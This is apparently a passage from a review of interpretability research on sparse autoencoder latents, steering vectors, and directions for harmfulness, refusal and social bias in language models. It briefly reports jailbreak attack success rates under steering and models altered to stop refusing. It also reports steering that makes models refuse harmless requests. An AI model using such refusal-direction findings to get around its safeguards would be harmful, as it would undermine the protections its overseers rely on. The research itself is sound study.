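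A latent in a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, which also limits the concepts it can represent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that one latent can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. Suppose one kind of hateful text sits at (2, 0), another at (−2, 0), and harmless text at (0, 0). No straight line puts both hateful kinds on one side and the harmless text on the other. Requiring several latents to be active at once doesn't help, because any region defined this way that contains both hateful points also contains the harmless one. A monitor could flag texts on which either of two latents is active, but then hate speech is a list that the researcher has compiled, as in a formative construct.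 Whether real hateful texts are arranged like this is an empirical question, and thousands of dimensions leave much more room to separate them from harmless text.

### Names that don't fit

A large SAE has too many latents for people to name by hand. Researchers usually have an AI model read texts that activate a latent and write a description of the latent. They then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on other texts.

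A true description of a latent can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues point out that finding a latent for a concept and finding a concept for a latent are different tasks that may have different answers. For example, a latent that is active on every picture of a tiger may look like a good tiger detector, but it may also be active on every picture of a car.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked the names given to latents in a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 32,000 latents per layer. Some were accurate. A coffee latent in layer 18 responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. A latent for the more abstract idea of regret and mourning also did what its name suggested.

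However, some latents responded to text that their names did not describe. A latent in layer 29 named "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin", and steering against it made the model complete a sentence about a funeral with "casket". A latent for Morocco responded to "morsel" and "morals". Another, described as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, responded just as readily to a photographer's exposure settings. One named after discussions of climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

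Five latents in layer 18 had names that mentioned coffee, on topics such as café culture and coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to fit each name and compared the latents' activity on them. The matching latent was the most active for only two of the five lists. The latent named "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison". In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the names fail a test of discriminant validity.

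Ronge and colleagues' examples show that a few well-chosen texts can expose a wrong name, but not how often names are wrong, because they were picked by hand. For a hate speech latent, the counterparts of "coffin" would be a news report that quotes a slur and a friendly use of a slur within the group it targets. The latent would also need testing on a polite essay that calls for expelling a minority.

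### Twenty-nine latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known attempt to control social bias with SAE latents is Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which studied a model now several generations old. Earlier that year, Anthropic had found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to match human concepts, and had shown that turning one up made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. The new study tested whether steering 29 latents also changed measurable social behaviour. Anthropic chose the latents for their names, which covered subjects such as ageism, gender roles, racism, political ideologies and neutrality.

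Anthropic steered with each of 29 latents at strengths from −20 to 20. It measured nine kinds of bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, and used other questions to measure opinions on abortion and immigration. It also tested general and medical knowledge. For all the latents, scores on the knowledge tests held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Ronge and colleagues note that this result only shows where steering does no damage; a latent with hardly any effect would pass the same test.

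Some latents did have an effect within the range. Increasing the steering strength of the "gender bias awareness" latent from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10%, the opposite of what the name suggests. The latent was named for the texts on which it was active, and those texts discuss gender bias without necessarily reducing it. In an example from *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024), the unsteered model completed a sentence about a nurse with both "he" and "she" versions. At a strength of 5, it wrote only "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession.

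The same latent raised the age bias score by 13%, more than it raised the gender bias score. Similarly, the "pro-life" latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while the latent about immigrants taking jobs increased them by 3.9.

Like other side effects of steering, this doesn't prove that the names are wrong, since the model may associate these opinions with each other, as many voters do. Anthropic's tests with ordinary prompts partly support that explanation. Telling the model to generally oppose abortion led to 51% anti-immigration answers, compared with 16% when it was told to generally support abortion rights. But telling it to strongly support abortion rights led to 41%, so a simple left-to-right scale doesn't explain the results.

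Turning up either of two latents, named for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, tended to lower the scores for all nine kinds of bias. At a strength of 5, "multiple perspectives" cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The nine biases may have a common cause, but the scores could also fall together because the model became more non-committal, since many BBQ questions have "can't be determined" as the right answer. The neutrality latent did slightly reduce accuracy, as it would if it also made the model hedge on questions that have a definite answer.

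Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a latent don't reliably predict what steering with it will do, and later work has mostly agreed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in up to 64 different contexts and compared how the model's next-token scores changed. They tested latents involved in recalling which country a city is in, using three types of SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Only 25 of the 10,632 latents with enough data changed the scores in one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had effects that varied but showed some simpler structure, usually spread over a few directions. Latents for a broad social concept such as bias may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect their effects to be more uniform than those of latents for recalling a city's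 country.

Hoang and colleagues also describe Arad and colleagues' distinction between latents that track patterns in the input and latents that have an understandable effect on the output. The "gender bias awareness" latent appears to track patterns in the input, but Anthropic tried to use it to steer the output.

### Finding parts that nobody specified

Most of these problems arise when someone tries to monitor or steer a concept they have already named. SAEs are more useful for finding out what a broad concept might contain. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and others argued for this distinction in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025).

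In Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's experiments, one latent in a dictionary of 4,096 was active on texts about transforming things. When they rewrote its direction as a combination of directions from their largest dictionary, it turned out to mix the word "transform" with electrical transformers, geometric transformations, the general idea of change and the Transformers films. These were connected largely by a shared word, not a single concept. A "toxicity" latent could similarly turn out to mix profanity, threats and arguments about politics, for instance. Extracting a direction from a contrast set gives no hint of such a mixture.

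Anthropic's list also divides social bias in ways that a researcher writing a contrast set might not think of. One latent is for sexist beliefs and another is for attitudes to working mothers and women's duties at home. Three more are for hatred of ethnic and religious groups, racism, and insulting language aimed especially at minorities.

Disagreement between dictionaries matters less when researchers use latents to generate hypotheses about which kinds of text might differ inside the model, because a second SAE with different latents supplies more hypotheses. Researchers have looked for parts of refusal, toxicity and moral judgement in this way. Each hypothesis needs its own test, since the three hate latents could, like the five coffee latents, have different names but behave much the same. A researcher could write insults without racism, and racist arguments without insults, and see whether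 different latents activate.

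## Harmfulness: one direction or many

CatQA, a dataset of questions that a chatbot is supposed to refuse, sorts harm into 11 categories with five subcategories each. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lists them all. Most are unsurprising, such as child abuse, malware, fraud and physical harm, but the list also includes adult content (such as erotic text), political campaigning (such as lobbying) and tailored financial advice (such as retirement planning).

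A list of 55 subcategories of harm that covers both ransomware and retirement planning looks like a formative construct, in which harmfulness is just the sum of the entries. The two have little in common except that a company might not want its chatbot to help with either, and retirement planning is legal and usually good for the person doing it. If a model nevertheless has one quantity that rises for all 55 subcategories, that quantity might track something these harms share. It might also track the policy, because developers train models to refuse requests on lists of this kind. The way researchers extracted the directions may also have created the common part.

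### Fifty-five probes with one main component

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of the 55 subcategories at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes classified about 90% of held-out examples correctly. The researchers then stacked the 55 directions and computed their singular components. At every layer but one, the first component accounted for at least 95% of the energy.

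Using this component to push the activations away from harm also raised the share of safe answers to 100 harmful requests from 89% to as much as 100%, with a small loss on a test of general knowledge. This steering cut the success rate of an automated method for writing jailbreaks from 94% to 50%, but in Qwen2-7B the same attack succeeded every time, with or without steering.

The 95% figure may be a result of the study's design rather than evidence that tax planning and terrorism point in almost the same direction. Shah and colleagues compared ten questions from each subcategory with ten instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests, and didn't subtract the average direction before computing the components. In the earlier example of a shared comparison group, the first component also reached 95% with 55 categories that had nothing in common.

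The probes' accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Twenty prompts contain a few hundred tokens, and a flat boundary in a space of 4,096 dimensions can separate almost any two groups of that size. Accuracy on the held-out examples is better evidence, but those examples came from the same small datasets. Shah and colleagues ran a harder test on 100 harmful requests from another collection, HarmBench, and 100 school maths problems, counting a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Average accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%, even though maths problems should be among the easiest texts to tell apart from harmful requests.

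The probes also failed a test of discriminant validity. When the researchers scored the words in 300 passages from a toxicity dataset, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten highest-scoring words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Other probes gave high scores to a sentence about a chef sharpening kitchen "weapons" (0.92) and one about the threat of thunderstorms (0.85).

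Shah and colleagues then deleted each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The average AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They suggest that the representation of each kind of harm is more complicated than a single direction. But it is at least as likely that CatQA questions differ from Alpaca instructions in several unrelated ways, any of which is enough to separate them.

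The differences among the 55 directions are no easier to interpret. When Shah and colleagues grouped the directions by similarity, the groups matched CatQA's categories no better than chance (the average score was 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The model may divide up harm differently from CatQA, but with ten questions per subcategory, much of the difference between directions may be noise.

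### Better data and an untrained network

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, makes a better case for one direction. The study used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to extract a direction in each of 12 small models from four families. The directions had an average AUROC of 0.982. On two collections of harmful requests not used in the extraction, the averages were at least 0.96. The most impressive result was on XSTest, a set of harmless requests written to look harmful. The directions separated harmful requests from these with averages of at least 0.975, much better than a direction that responded only to alarming words would do.

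Llorente-Saguer also removed a punctuation cue that could have confounded the experiment. Every request in the harmful training set ended with a full stop, but almost none of the Alpaca instructions did, so a classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUROC above 0.99.

One of the study's arguments for a single direction is weaker than it looks. After removing the difference-in-means direction and searching for a new one, Llorente-Saguer got an average AUROC of only 0.598 in four instruction-trained models, and concluded that the signal is concentrated along one direction. But removing a difference-in-means direction makes the two averages coincide, which leaves very little for a new direction to detect. The same would happen in the earlier example with four perpendicular kinds of harm, even though the pooled direction there isn't a common cause of anything. Shah and colleagues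 instead removed the direction given by a probe's weights, which can leave much of the difference between the averages in place. That probably explains part of why the two studies' results differ.

The success on new datasets is more convincing. But collections of harmful requests tend to cover many of the same kinds of harm, so testing on new datasets doesn't replace leaving one kind out of the extraction.

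A direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts even in a network that has learned nothing, which is another reason for caution. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace extracted directions for seven kinds of harm from 39 saved versions of the model Olmo 3 7B, starting with its random initial weights. They used up to 1,000 harmful prompts of each kind and, again, Alpaca for the harmless ones. With the random weights, the AUROC was already very high, and some of the pattern of similarities among the seven directions was already present. A random network can't represent harmfulness, but its activations do depend on which words are in the text, and that was enough to produce both results.

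Maruyama and Pace tried to remove this shortcut by having a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. For some kinds of harm, the AUROC in early versions of the model fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to 1, even with random weights. They succeeded with a test set in which each harmless request was an edited copy of a harmful one, with the same structure. On this set, the untrained network scored near chance and the AUROC rose during training, as expected for something the model learns.

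In the finished model, the seven directions were similar but distinct. Violence and non-violent crime were close to the general direction, discrimination was further away, and privacy violations were furthest. This pattern probably reflects both real structure and the use of a shared comparison group. Sharing a comparison group makes all the directions more similar, so it can't easily explain why privacy is an outlier, but unusual wording in the privacy prompts could.

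### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Llorente-Saguer also found that the direction depends on which tokens' activations are used. One method took each activation's highest value across all the tokens of the request, and the other used only the last token before the answer. In the same layer, the two methods gave directions about 73° apart (a cosine of about 0.29). Removing the second direction hardly affected how well the first method detected harm.

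This makes sense if the model represents harmfulness in one place and its response in another. Earlier work found that a single direction strongly influences whether a model refuses, and people often assumed that this direction represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

Harmfulness and refusal are hard to separate because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the model's internal representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some markers that the chat format adds. They report that at the end of the request, the representations grouped by harmfulness, while at the end of the prompt,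 they grouped by whether the model answered or refused. A harmful request that the model went on to answer was therefore still close to other harmful requests at the end of the request.

The harmfulness and refusal directions, extracted at the two tokens, are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. Steering along either one can make a model refuse a harmless request, so a standard steering test wouldn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues instead told the model that a user wanted to do something, such as bake a cake, and asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

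This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. In the comments on an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader questioned whether "No" should count as a refusal, since the model is answering the question rather than declining to. The researchers replied that "refusal" describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce words with that kind of meaning, including "No". Steering along the refusal direction also produced "No" when the user wanted to build a bomb. So the direction may simply make "No" more likely, whatever the model has concluded about the request.

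Llorente-Saguer's results also support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. Four of the 12 models were versions that other people had modified to stop them from refusing. Harm was as easy to detect in these as in the originals, with AUROCs within 0.003. The information that a request is harmful therefore doesn't depend on the model being disposed to refuse it.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that harmfulness directions varied between kinds of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. If that is right, different harms appear to share one direction partly because the model refuses them all. Requests for ransomware and for personal investment advice would produce similar activations at the end of the prompt because the model is about to refuse both.

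### What remains after removing general harm

The best evidence on the harms themselves comes from Park, Jeong and colleagues, who replaced Alpaca with matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. One pair matched a request for help with a hidden indoor cannabis farm to a request about growing tomatoes in the same way. They collected 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 from all the categories together. They then extracted difference-in-means directions from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the activations at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues had done for harmfulness.

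Let v_c be the difference for category c, and v̂_g the general direction from the mixed pairs, scaled to length 1. The category residual is what remains of v_c after removing its component along the general direction:

ṽ_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

If all 11 category directions were perpendicular to each other and equally long, the general direction would have a cosine of about 0.30 with each, and every residual would keep 95% of its original length. If they all lay along one line and differed only in length, the residuals would be only noise. Park, Jeong and colleagues don't report where the real directions fall between these extremes. They rely on Shah and colleagues for the claim that the categories share a large component, and their own experiments test the effects of the residuals.

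They added each residual to 100 harmless requests and asked the models whether the request could cause harm, with the same two possible answers as before. If everything that makes a request look harmful lay along the general direction, the residuals should have had no effect. Several did have one:

| Effect on how often the models called a harmless request harmful | Category residuals |
|---|---|
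| Large in all three models | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or close to none | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

In Qwen, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points. The residuals in the bottom row received a push of the same size, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

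This is a problem for the view that harmfulness is one direction. A monitor that used only the general direction would ignore part of what makes these models treat hate as harmful. The experiment shows that the residuals can influence the models, but it doesn't measure how much they normally do so. The researchers scaled all the residuals to the same length before adding them, so a residual that made up a small part of its category's direction had as much influence as one that made up most of it.

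The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. A second set of 100 harmless requests gave nearly the same results. The reliability is excellent, and with 11 categories, agreement this close is very unlikely to be luck. However, all three sets of directions came from the same taxonomy and the same kind of prompt pairs. If the harmful prompts about adult content are more explicit than those about fraud, that difference would affect every model's results. Testing this would require prompt pairs from different writers.

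The order may reflect two broad kinds of harm in the list. Hate and adult content are objectionable as text, whereas instructions for malware or fraud are harmful because of what somebody does with them. An average over all 11 categories might represent the second kind better and leave more of the first in the residuals. If so, the residuals for hate and adult content should resemble each other, which the cosines between residuals would help to test.

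The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so harmfulness and refusal always occur together in the contrast set. Reading the activations at the end of the request should reduce this confound, and the residuals' effects on refusal suggest that it did. The residual for hate made Qwen call many requests harmful but refuse only 1.0% of them. The residual for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by just 5.1 points but led to refusals 7.1% of the time.

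Park, Jeong and colleagues then added a residual at one layer, where it is perpendicular to the general harm direction by construction, and measured the activation's cosine with the general direction at each later layer. For most categories, the cosine rose more than it did after adding random perpendicular vectors of the same size. The effect was usually largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers. It also grew with the added residual's size, which reached 60% of the activation's length, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

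This result suggests that both sides could be partly right. The model might detect hate, fraud and self-harm separately and then combine the results into a general signal. That signal would be formative, but computed by the model itself. A direction for it could justifiably be labelled "harmfulness" even if the harms have no common cause, although it would depend on the weight the model gives each kind. This is still only a hypothesis, because nobody has shown that the later layers use the general direction in this way.

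A direction also depends on the layer it comes from. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) tracked self-harm, a single subcategory of harmfulness, through the layers of four models on two datasets. Directions in neighbouring layers were similar, with average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92. Between the first and last thirds of each network, the average fell to between 0.14 and 0.38. In Gemma, the signal was also spread across the space rather than concentrated in one direction. Even for a concept much narrower than harmfulness, a direction taken from an early layer can't be used in a late one.

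### Eleven kinds of refusal

If harms differ but refusal is shared across them, one direction should capture refusal more easily than harmfulness. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal. Some involve safety, such as refusing requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others involve requests that are unclear, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks or treat the model as a person. One kind involves harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

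In Gemma-2-9B, directions for different kinds of request typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions extracted repeatedly for the same kind, using new samples, had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so noise doesn't explain the differences. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for unclear or impossible requests. Directions for safety requests from one dataset grouped with those for safety requests from other datasets, rather than with those for unclear requests from the same dataset. The concept mattered more than the source, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske recommended looking for.

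The similarities are harder to interpret than the differences because 10 of the 11 directions used harmless requests from the same pool, and that overlap alone could produce cosines of 0.4 to 0.6.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether the "refusal" direction represents refusal. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it refused, comparing each with harmless requests that it answered. Both comparisons contrast refusing with answering, so the two directions should have been similar if they represented refusal. The cosine between the two averages was only about 0.12. The directions for harmless requests were less consistent with each other, at 0.77, but this inconsistency is far too small to explain the gap. In Gemma, the usual "refusal" direction seems to contain a lot of information specifically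 about harmful requests. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations just before the answer group by what the model does, though the two studies used different models.

Steering along any of the 11 directions made models refuse more often, and Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a single control knob. But their main results exaggerate how alike the directions are. At the strength they used for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones, so the directions had little room to differ. With weaker steering, the direction for questions with no definite answer and the one for mistaken refusals both brought refusals of harmful requests to about 95%, but the first led to refusals of 40% of harmless requests and the second to refusals of 65%.

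The refusals also differed in the reasons they gave. An AI judge classified the reasons Gemma gave under steering. Every refusal cited the model's limitations when Gemma was steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, and safety or ethics when it was steered with the direction for inappropriate topics. The pattern was less clear in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

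Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect of wording by adding Gemma's direction for harmful content to questions about its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. The model refuses these questions anyway, usually by talking about itself. Adding the direction raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions. So a direction taken from just before the answer and labelled "harmfulness" may partly represent the wording of a standard apology.

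They also extracted a direction for questions about the system prompt and compared two ways of calculating directions, difference-in-means and a support vector machine (a type of linear probe).

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Harmful content, two different methods | 0.68 |
| Harmful content and system prompt questions, same method | 0.25 |
| Harmful content and system prompt questions, different methods | 0.24 |

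Here the concept matters much more than the method of calculation. But this is a weak test of convergent validity, because both methods used the same ten prompts per category, and Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge that a linear classifier can perfectly separate any groups this small in 3,584 dimensions.

Joad and colleagues used SAEs to look for what the 11 kinds of refusal have in common. For each kind, they ranked latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. At layer 20, 893 of the top 1,000 latents were on all 11 lists. The researchers describe these as a shared core, alongside a smaller number of latents for particular topics and styles of refusal.

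The size of that core is doubtful. Only about 91 latents are active on an average token in the layer-20 SAE that Khindkar and Povarova used, which is from the same collection and about the same size. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many latents that were rarely or never active on the prompts, and ties among these could produce most of the overlap. The steering results are better evidence of a common component, since steering with just ten latents per category also increased refusals, while random latents had much weaker effects.

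Even the latents near the top of the lists don't have a stable meaning. An AI model labeled latent 550 as harmful public communications when given examples from all the datasets, but as unsupported formats when given only requests beyond the model's abilities. Latent 7137 was about missing attachments in one setting, malware and doxxing (publishing somebody's private details) in another, and translating attached media in a third. These latents might belong to a general mechanism for refusing, or they might respond to something much simpler, such as a request to produce a particular kind of document.

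## Social bias: gender, race and other kinds

Researchers have used the word "bias" for properties of word lists, texts, predictions and decisions, whereas harmfulness directions all sort requests. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that about one in six gave only vague reasons for studying it, or none. Researchers have used "racial bias" for three quite different findings. In one, the embeddings of names common among African Americans were closer to unpleasant words than those of European American names. In another, programs that rate the emotion in a sentence gave different ratings depending on whose name was in it. In the third, toxicity detectors rated tweets with features of African American English as more offensive.

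### Four senses of "bias"

A model that screens job applications may encode gender, meaning that a probe can predict from the model's activations whether the applicant is a woman. It may associate gender with a stereotype, for example by predicting "she" after a sentence about a nurse. It may treat people unequally, so that changing the name on an application changes the result. It may also produce unequal outcomes, such as fewer interviews for women overall.

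Let f(x, g) be the probability of an interview for application x from somebody in group g. Then the last two senses are

unequal treatment: f(x, man) − f(x, woman), for the same x

unequal outcomes: (average of f over men's applications) − (average of f over women's applications)

Suppose a model screens job applicants without using gender, but rejects everyone with a career gap and interviews the rest. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap, 70% of the women and 90% of the men get an interview. A model can also encode gender perfectly and use it only to get the pronouns right in a reply.

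A gender direction is evidence only that the model encodes gender. To call it a bias direction, researchers also need evidence that the model uses it in stereotyping or making decisions, a link they have often assumed. Blodgett and colleagues found 30 papers whose stated motivation included the unfair allocation of things like jobs and credit, but only four with a technique for measuring or reducing it, while 58 had a technique for stereotypes. They consider stereotypes harmful in their own right, so they don't dismiss this work as unimportant.

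### Removing gender from word embeddings

The idea of a bias direction goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). The analogy in its title came from word embeddings trained on Google News. One direction in these embeddings captured much of the difference between pairs such as "she" and "he". When Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations on this direction, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "captain" were at the "he" end.

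They also described indirect bias between words that have no gender by definition. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of that association to gender. As a remedy, they deleted the gender component from every word except those that are gendered by definition, like "mother" and "queen".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that removing the gender direction from word embeddings leaves much of the gender association in place. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female of the supposedly neutral words and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender association 99.9% of the time before the removal and 92.5% of the time after it. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the most gendered words predicted the original association of 4,000 others with 98% accuracy before the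 removal and 89% after it.

Deleting the gender direction can leave two words almost as similar to each other as before. Suppose two words each score 0.3 on that direction and have a cosine of 0.60 with each other. The deletion takes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 off their dot product, and after scaling both words back to length 1, their cosine is still 0.56. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

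Some of those clusters would probably exist without any stereotype. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male words included "rookie" and "training camp", so an algorithm could separate many of them by subject alone. But a program that screens CVs could use the clusters whatever their origin. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the direction can measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

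### Gender in language models

The same gap between encoding and bias appears in language models. Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, looked for a gender direction in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Fabien tested each candidate by swapping the component along it between two sentences, such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is", and checking whether the probability of "pink" changed to match. Directions found by ordinary probes did badly. A direction optimised to make such swaps work on simple sentences about pronouns also worked on the colour sentences and on French ones, so the model seems to use it both for grammar and for at least one stereotype. But Fabien later noted that removing this direction does not consistently reduce bias on gender benchmarks.

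Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, had more success with eight other models. They asked each model which gender a sentence described and computed

s = P(female) − P(male)

from the probabilities of its next word. They then built a direction by averaging activations weighted by s, after subtracting the average activation for sentences that the model considered neutral. Their bias score is the typical size of s (its root mean square). Deleting the component along the direction lowered this from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary difference-in-means got the same models to 0.08 and 0.60.

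However, the question was which gender the sentence described, and the researchers neutralised explicitly gendered words in only half of the dataset. A model that correctly answers "female" for a sentence containing "she" therefore gets a high bias score, so part of the improvement may be a loss of reading comprehension.

Their other tests are more relevant to stereotypes. In Qwen-1.8B, scores on the direction correlated 0.82 with the model's preference for "she" or "he" in sentences about occupations. Most of these new sentences scored as female even when the model preferred "he", so the correction worked well only after the researchers recentred the activations using a third of the sentences. When they asked the model what people with various first names did for a living, removing the direction narrowed the gap between male and female names for most of the job titles with the largest gaps.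 This is decent evidence that the encoding of gender contributes to one kind of stereotyping in one small model.

### A vector for each kind of bias

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) started from stereotypes instead of groups. They extracted a steering vector from Mistral 7B for each of eight kinds of bias in the BBQ benchmark. Each vector was the first principal component of the activation differences within 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question about two people and differed only in the letter of the answer, with one letter standing for a less stereotyped choice. The table gives accuracy on new BBQ questions for four of the eight kinds.

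| Kind of bias | No intervention | Instruction to be fair | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40.5% | 55.8% | 67.3% |
| Gender | 53.0% | 56.3% | 67.0% |
| Race | 55.5% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| Religion | 51.2% | 65.7% | 58.0% |

Across all eight kinds of bias, steering raised accuracy by an average of 12.8 percentage points. The gain was 8.3 points on a benchmark that uses jailbreaks and about 1 point on StereoSet, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to ones that contradict the stereotype. The religion vector made results on StereoSet worse.

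Siddique and colleagues tuned each of their eight vectors for its own kind of bias and left interactions between kinds to future work, so nobody knows whether the vectors represent eight separate biases, or whether the age vector would have worked just as well on race. In their example, a car carrying David Li and Timothy Schneider runs a red light, and the model has to say who was driving. It answered "David Li" without steering and "Can't answer" with it. A general tendency to choose "Can't answer" would raise the model's scores on tests for every kind of bias whenever that is the right option, much as Anthropic's neutrality latent may have done. Separate results for questions that have a definite answer would help rule this out.

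*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) provides some evidence that interventions on individual neurons transfer between kinds of bias. Strengthening neurons identified using questions about race reduced gender bias, and strengthening those identified using questions about gender reduced religious bias. The paper attributes this to shared internal representations of bias.

Transfer can also occur without a shared direction. *CogBias* (2026) reports a similar experiment on four families of cognitive bias, which are systematic errors of judgement rather than prejudices about groups. Vectors for one family worked about as well on the others. But in all eight combinations of model and direction, a vector perpendicular to the learned one had a statistically indistinguishable effect. The vectors seem to have transferred because disturbing the model in almost any direction had the same effect. A claim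 that several social biases share a direction needs the same control.

### When reducing one bias increases another

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested whether reducing one kind of stereotype also reduces others. They applied four techniques to ten models, targeting one kind of stereotype in StereoSet at a time (race, religion, gender or profession) and measuring all four, for a total of 640 evaluations. The untargeted stereotypes did not consistently decrease, as they should if a single quantity produced them all, or stay the same, as they should if each had its own.

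A StereoSet item has a context, such as "My neighbor is Hispanic", and three possible next sentences. One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. The language score L is the percentage of items for which the model finds at least one of the two relevant sentences more probable than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score S is the percentage for which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is

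L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The techniques significantly improved the combined score for the targeted kind of bias in only 20.6% of cases. They significantly worsened it for the other kinds in 31.5% of cases, far more often than expected by chance. Techniques aimed at stereotypes about professions lowered the combined score even for professions, by an average of 3.2 points.

Two of the techniques removed a direction that the researchers had extracted from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", or "Black person" and "White person". These directions represent group attributes, so the experiment tests whether removing the encoding of a group also removes stereotypes about it. Removing the direction lowered the stereotype score in only 35% of runs when done at one layer and 42.5% when done at the last five layers. Editing the model's weights to make stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally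 probable lowered the score in 72.5% of runs. The weak results from removing directions agree well with Gonen and Goldberg's results on word embeddings.

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between the model's representations of race, religion and gender. That may be right, since some of the largest improvements were also in kinds of bias they hadn't targeted. But the combined score also falls if the model becomes worse at language, and the language score did fall in seven of the ten models. Repeating the removals with random directions would show how much of the harm is general damage. The results for religion are especially noisy because, with only 78 items, a single changed preference moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) similarly concludes that steering a model's persona redistributes bias instead of reducing it.

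### Dialect as a proxy for race

Most of this work concerns stereotypes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) studied unequal treatment in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They steered models during simulated decisions about criminal defendants, borrowers, university applicants and patients. If steering along a gender or race vector changes the decisions, the model depends on that attribute.

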